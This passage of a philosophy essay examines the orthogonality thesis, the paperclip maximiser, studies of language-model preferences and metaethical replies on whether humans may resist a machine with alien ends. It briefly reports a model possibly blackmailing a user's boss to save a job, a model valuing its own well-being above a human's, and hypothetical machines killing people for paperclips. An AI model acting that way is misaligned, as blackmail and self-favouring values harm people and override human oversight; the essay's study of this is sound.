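Drexler takes the idea that intelligence and goals are orthogonal further than Bostrom did. He reasons that if intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal with it, it need not bring any goal at all. Some people doubt this. In an online discussion headed *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one commenter said that he could plan the destruction of the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that the question was whether he could plan it without wanting anything. A novelist who plans a perfect bank robbery doesn't want to rob a bank, but she does want to finish her novel. This is a good reply, but Drexler can agree that a planner needs some aim while it plans, and say that the user supplies it. We would have to study systems working on long tasks to find out whether the user's aim becomes a lasting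 aim of the system.

Heylighen instead concludes from the history of human drives that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together from the same texts. A model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would never propose human flesh as a raw material, he argues, because nothing people write makes that a plausible next step. He also argues that no highly intelligent agent could pursue only paperclips. He estimates that a game of chess has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, and the real world has vastly more. An agent can cope with so many possibilities only if it has many values to help it decide what to ignore.

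The argument about chess proves less than it needs to. Chess programs play better than any human with winning as their only goal and without examining every sequence of moves. Heylighen says that such shortcuts depend on the particular problem, which is often true. But a machine could learn what tends to matter in the world without caring about any of it for its own sake, just as a burglar can learn what makes people feel safe without wanting them to be safe.

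His point about training is better, but it shows only that models learn knowledge and values together, not that the two can't be separated. He also accepts that a model trying to save its user's job might think of blackmailing the user's boss, and that developers need to train models not to do such things. If so, a model that has learned from human writing may still consider some bad means to an end.

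The three cases compare as follows:

| | Human beings | The paperclip maximiser | Language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the goals come from | Natural selection, learning and upbringing | We stipulate them | Human writing, rewards in training and users' instructions |
| How many there are | Many, often in conflict | One | Many preferences, but it is unclear which of them, if any, are final goals |
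| When they change | With age, experience and reflection | Only when a change would lead to more paperclips | When developers retrain the model or the task changes |

### What language models seem to prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out whether language models have coherent preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They put the options in both orders and combined the answers, because models don't always answer the same way twice. They then looked for a utility function that would fit each model's answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility varies from one occasion to another. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then:

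P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Utility functions fitted the answers of larger models better. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle, like Priya's with her fruit, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

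The models' preferences also grew more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train them on much the same text, which would explain the similarity without assuming that the models were all discovering what is worth wanting. Some of the preferences are also hard to see as discoveries of that kind. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

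Later work suggests that we shouldn't take those figures too literally. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would change a rate of ten American lives to about four or about twenty-five. The paperclip maximiser's rates would stay the same across all these tasks.

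It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a test of seven models on essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. The researchers linked each piece of work to an outcome that the model ranked either high or low, and blind judges found no reliable difference in quality between the two. Direct instructions about effort did make a difference in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could do better or worse work. A paperclip maximiser would have written the best essay it could if it expected a better essay to lead to a billion paperclips.

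Other evidence suggests that asking models what they prefer is the wrong method. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than the preferences the models stated. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, so models may have more settled aims than the essay test suggests, but different ones from those they report.

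These findings are relevant to predicting what current systems will do, and they give us little reason to think that a language model is a paperclip maximiser. But they don't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible agents and could be true even if every existing system wanted nothing. They also don't bear on whether paperclips are worth wanting. If language models consistently ranked relief from agony above any number of paperclips, that would not independently support the objectivist, because the models would have learned the ranking from us.

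## What follows if no ultimate end is more rational than another

Studying machines can't tell us which ends are worth having. Suppose nothing else can either, and reason favours no final end over any other. It would not follow that nothing matters, that human ends are no better than the machine's, or that we would have no ground for resisting a machine that was about to turn us into paperclips. People who come to believe that no end is more rational than another sometimes draw these conclusions, and the one about resistance is the hardest to answer.

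### Despair and indifference

The philosopher R. M. Hare once had a young Swiss guest who read Camus and despaired because he had come to think that nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for. Hare himself thought we use it to express concern, and the guest soon admitted that he was concerned about many things. Kahane (2016) retells the story in *If Nothing Matters* and says that, at least by Hare's account, the crisis was over.

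Parfit complained that Hare never tried to remind his guest that some things, such as suffering, do matter. J. L. Mackie had raised a less comforting possibility. Perhaps Parfit is right about what people mean by "matters", and Hare is right that nothing in the world fits that meaning. The guest could then have argued as follows:

1. Nothing matters objectively, that is, regardless of what anyone cares about.
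2. For something to matter is for it to matter objectively.
3. So nothing matters.

Someone who accepts the argument about paperclips will probably accept step 1, but she needs a separate argument for step 2. Parfit came close to accepting step 2. In a review of *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a 2017 collection of essays on Parfit, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli explains that Parfit saw only two options, his own kind of objectivism and something that amounts to nihilism. Larry Temkin replied in the same collection that values can be more or less robust, with many possibilities in between. For example, friendship might matter only to creatures like us, and still matter to us a great deal.

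Even if both steps are true, the guest had no reason to despair. As Kahane points out, if nothing matters, then it doesn't matter that nothing matters. Nor is there a reason to become indifferent. A woman who cancels her dental appointment because nothing matters is assuming that she needs a reason to mind the pain but doesn't need one to stop minding it. If there are no reasons, she has no more reason to stop minding the pain than to go on minding it. Nagel thought irony was a better response to an absurd life than Camus's defiance, but as Kahane says, this can't be a recommendation either.

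Kahane is more worried about what believing in nihilism would do to people. Someone convinced that nothing matters will stop believing that justice or knowledge matters, just as someone convinced that there are no witches stops believing that her neighbour is one. People also tend to stop caring about things they think are worthless, as a man might give up birdwatching once he decides it is pointless. Kahane therefore thinks convinced nihilists are very unlikely to go on as before. He concludes that we have reason to avoid becoming nihilists in case nihilism is false.

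This seems a reasonable prediction about some ends. A historian may care who drafted an obscure treaty only because she thinks the question is worth answering. But people get hungry whether or not they think food is worth wanting, so the basic drives we share with other animals would probably survive. Kahane's argument also assumes that people believe their ends have objective value, and someone who agrees with Hare has no such belief to lose.

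### Equal value is a further claim

Two ends could be equally rational and still differ in value, just as two novels can be equally free of spelling mistakes without being equally good. A critic may object that we have other standards for judging novels, whereas reason is the only standard for judging ends. But if reason is the only standard and doesn't apply to final ends, we can't judge them equal in value either.

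To say that human happiness and paperclips are equally good is to make a claim about value. Someone who believed it might be willing to toss a coin to decide whether to save a child or a crate of paperclips. The argument about paperclips doesn't support tossing the coin. Even nihilism doesn't, because a nihilist in Kahane's sense thinks that every claim about value is false, including the claim that happiness and paperclips are equally good.

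Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn think that when we call happiness better than paperclips, we are expressing an attitude rather than describing a fact. Calling them equally good also expresses an attitude, one that hardly anyone has. An expressivist can accept that the paperclip maximiser's end breaks no rule of reason and still sincerely call that end worthless, without contradiction.

The philosopher Bruce Russell objects that expressivists are committed to relativism, because for them things are right or wrong only by some standard. Sepielli thinks this objection fails, and he seems to be right. A woman who condemns bear-baiting expresses her own standard, but she is talking about the bears. She need not think bear-baiting would become acceptable if she stopped minding it.

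Blackburn calls his position quasi-realism because he thinks an expressivist can earn the right to talk about truth and error in ethics much as realists do. Street doubts that this leaves him better placed than realists to explain how we know what is valuable. She imagines two people, Ann and Ben, who have different normative standards. If the truth doesn't depend on what either of them thinks, it is hard to see why Ann should expect her standards to match it better than Ben's do. Blackburn replies in *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such* that his view is better off than the extreme, sceptical realism with which Street compares it. Ann can give reasons for thinking Ben is wrong, but she will have to rely on her own standards to do so. Our reasons for thinking the machine is wrong about paperclips would likewise rely on our own standards.

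On Street's own view, Humean constructivism, truths about value depend on the valuer's standpoint. Happiness is worth far more than paperclips from a human standpoint, but paperclips are worth more from the machine's standpoint, if it values things in the relevant sense. Neither standpoint supports the claim that the two are equally valuable, and on Street's view there is no neutral standpoint that could.

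The problem with this view is clearest in Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula who aims only at making others suffer. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people, though she can add that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him. Constructivists may also have trouble with people less coherent than Caligula. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that when someone's judgments conflict, constructivists have to deny that she has any reason for any of her options. If so, a woman torn between her career and her sick father could have no reason to choose either, even though a machine that aims only at making paperclips would have plenty of reasons to make them.

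Objectivists who use "rational" to mean only "coherent" can call the machine perfectly rational and its end worthless. But most of them can't accept that there is no better reason to want happiness than to want paperclips, because they think there are reasons to value whatever is good in itself. If the argument about paperclips shows that there are no such reasons, they would have to give up the claim that happiness is objectively better, but they still wouldn't have to say that happiness and paperclips are equally good.

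### Pebbles and nests

In August 2008, Yudkowsky published *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, a parable about a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps contained 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a leader named Biko proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and educated Pebblesorters took centuries to turn against him. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19.

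Readers can work out that a heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles, which the Pebblesorters have missed. Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher's display was persuasive because 1,957 is 19 × 103.

Some Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, think that no heap is really correct or incorrect, and warn that an artificial intelligence might decide to make heaps of 8. Most Pebblesorters find this absurd. They think a superintelligence would see which heaps were correct, and that even a machine designed to make heaps of 91 would notice the error and rewrite its goal. The relativists are mistaken because 91 really isn't prime. The majority are right about that, but they overlook the possibility that a machine could know it and still make heaps of 91, because it had never been trying to make prime ones.

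In chapter 5 of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares turned the Pebblesorters into birdlike aliens who feel that a nest ought to contain a prime number of stones. *Orthogonality*, part of the book's online supplement, continues a conversation between two birds. One worries that if other species don't care about the number of stones, correctness must be arbitrary. The other replies that thirteen really is correct, and that an alien who wants something else is not disagreeing with them about thirteen. She adds that meeting an alien with no sense of humour wouldn't prove that no jokes are funny. The birds' tastes also aren't arbitrary in the sense that they could change them on a whim, since her friend can't make himself prefer chocolate seed to vanilla.

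The parable illustrates well how a claim can be true without moving everyone who understands it, but "good" may not work like "prime". Yudkowsky thinks that a future in which people repeated one perfect experience for ever would be worth almost nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says in *An even deeper atheism* that some of his friends hold values on which such a future would be fine. If "good" just refers to whatever complicated property each speaker cares about, Yudkowsky and these friends may be talking about different properties, as the birds and the aliens are, yet they seem to disagree about which future would be better.

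Gibbard thinks that deciding what one ought to do is deciding what to do, and that people can disagree in their plans even if they agree about all the facts. On his view, we may also disagree with the paperclip maximiser, if it has thoughts about what to do. We could then say that it is wrong to make paperclips out of people, but we would be expressing our own plan, not pointing out something the machine had overlooked.

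### Whether we may resist an agent that has made no mistake

People pile up sandbags against a flood because they want to keep their homes, not because they think the river has made a mistake. A father who bars the door against the paperclip maximiser likewise acts out of love for his children, and he would have the same motive even if the machine's end were as rational as his own. The two conflict because their ends are incompatible, and neither has to be wrong about anything for that to happen.

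Someone who thinks we should stand aside unless we can prove the machine irrational is relying on an end of her own, perhaps fairness between agents. That may be a good end, but if reason favours no final end, it doesn't favour hers either. The father can reasonably ask why he should give up his children for her idea of fairness.

This answer explains why people would resist, but it may not show that they should. Writers on artificial agents sometimes treat terminal goals as the source of all "shoulds". On this view, the father should protect his children because their survival is one of his terminal goals. But calling a goal terminal only describes the agent, by saying that it wants the goal for its own sake. A man who learns that revenge is one of his final ends can still wonder whether to take it. Anyone who thinks that he should, or that the machine should make paperclips, needs the further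 premise that agents have reason to pursue whatever they ultimately want, and Quinn's radio man was a case against that premise.

Subjectivists accept the premise and can say that the father has a reason. An expressivist can answer the objection without that premise. When the father asks himself what to do, he thinks about what will happen to his children, not about his own psychology. He concludes that he should bar the door, and on Gibbard's view this conclusion is a decision to bar it. He doesn't infer this conclusion from a fact about his terminal goals, so it doesn't matter that no such inference would be valid. An objectivist will find this unsatisfying, because the father wants to know whether his decision is right, and the expressivist has only explained how people make such decisions.

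### A contest of power

If each side acts from its own ends and neither is mistaken, it seems that the stronger side simply wins, and many people will feel that this leaves out something important. Sepielli suggests that this is much of why people care whether values are objective. He quotes Nietzsche on how a moral order can protect the weak from nihilism by giving people a different rank from the one they have in worldly power.

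If there were objective values, the paperclip maximiser's victims would have a valid complaint against it whatever it thought, though it could still ignore those values. Without objective values, we can still say that the machine wronged the people it killed, but only by our own standards.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, whose title uses a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, Carlsmith argues that talk of a contest leaves out much of what humans value. Besides wanting the world to contain certain things, we have long ethical and political traditions about how to treat those who want something else, including respect for their property, bodies and private lives. Being nice, in his sense, involves giving some weight to what others want just because they want it. He mentions an interview in which Yudkowsky asked Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer owned by very slow-moving aliens.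 They eventually agreed that Fridman wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens to escape, even though the aliens wanted a very different society.

Carlsmith's main example is a group of people who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, but they spend most of their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. A liberal would leave them alone, as she would people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. Carlsmith points out that utilitarianism, taken to its theoretical limit, is less tolerant, because it would require converting the collectors, and everyone else, into whatever arrangement of matter produced pleasure most efficiently.

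Suppose the paperclip enthusiasts legally become the most powerful group on Earth. They never harm anyone, and everybody else keeps a generous backyard, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes competing with such people for unclaimed galaxies from defending oneself against someone who kills and steals. He thinks violence is much easier to justify in self-defence, and that attacking peaceful neighbours to put their resources to better use would make us the aggressors.

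We can therefore justify resisting the paperclip maximiser without first showing that paperclips are a bad thing to want. We can object that it kills people and takes what belongs to them, and we would object just as strongly to a machine that did this to make great art. That objection would not justify attacking a machine that made paperclips peacefully. Carlsmith is inclined to extend some of this tolerance even to sophisticated machines that may have no feelings, partly because he doubts that our concept of consciousness is clear enough to settle who deserves tolerance.

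He also thinks that regarding people as enemies just because their values differ from ours would have unwelcome results. People's values differ, and if small differences become enormous when someone gains unlimited power, most of us might look like paperclip maximisers to one another. In the extreme case, a person could trust only herself, and only as she is now, since reading a book or falling in love might change what she wants.

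Carlsmith's norms of tolerance differ from a taste for paperclips because they are rules for what to do when people's ends conflict. Agents who share them can settle many disputes without fighting, and even agents who don't may find cooperation worthwhile while the others are strong enough to resist. A critic can still object that tolerance is just another human end, no more rational than making paperclips, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that his norms are neutral or that every agent would come to accept them. If a much stronger machine shared none of these norms, the complaint about power would be correct, and Carlsmith accepts that liberal societies sometimes need force to defend themselves.

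The norms also leave hard questions about where the boundaries lie. Carlsmith asks whether a government could tax rich paperclip enthusiasts to help many poor staple-lovers. He admits that a society could respect property and pass its laws democratically while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared from the world. To prevent that, people who care about these things would need enough power to sustain them, and would have to use it to promote them as well as to protect everyone's property.
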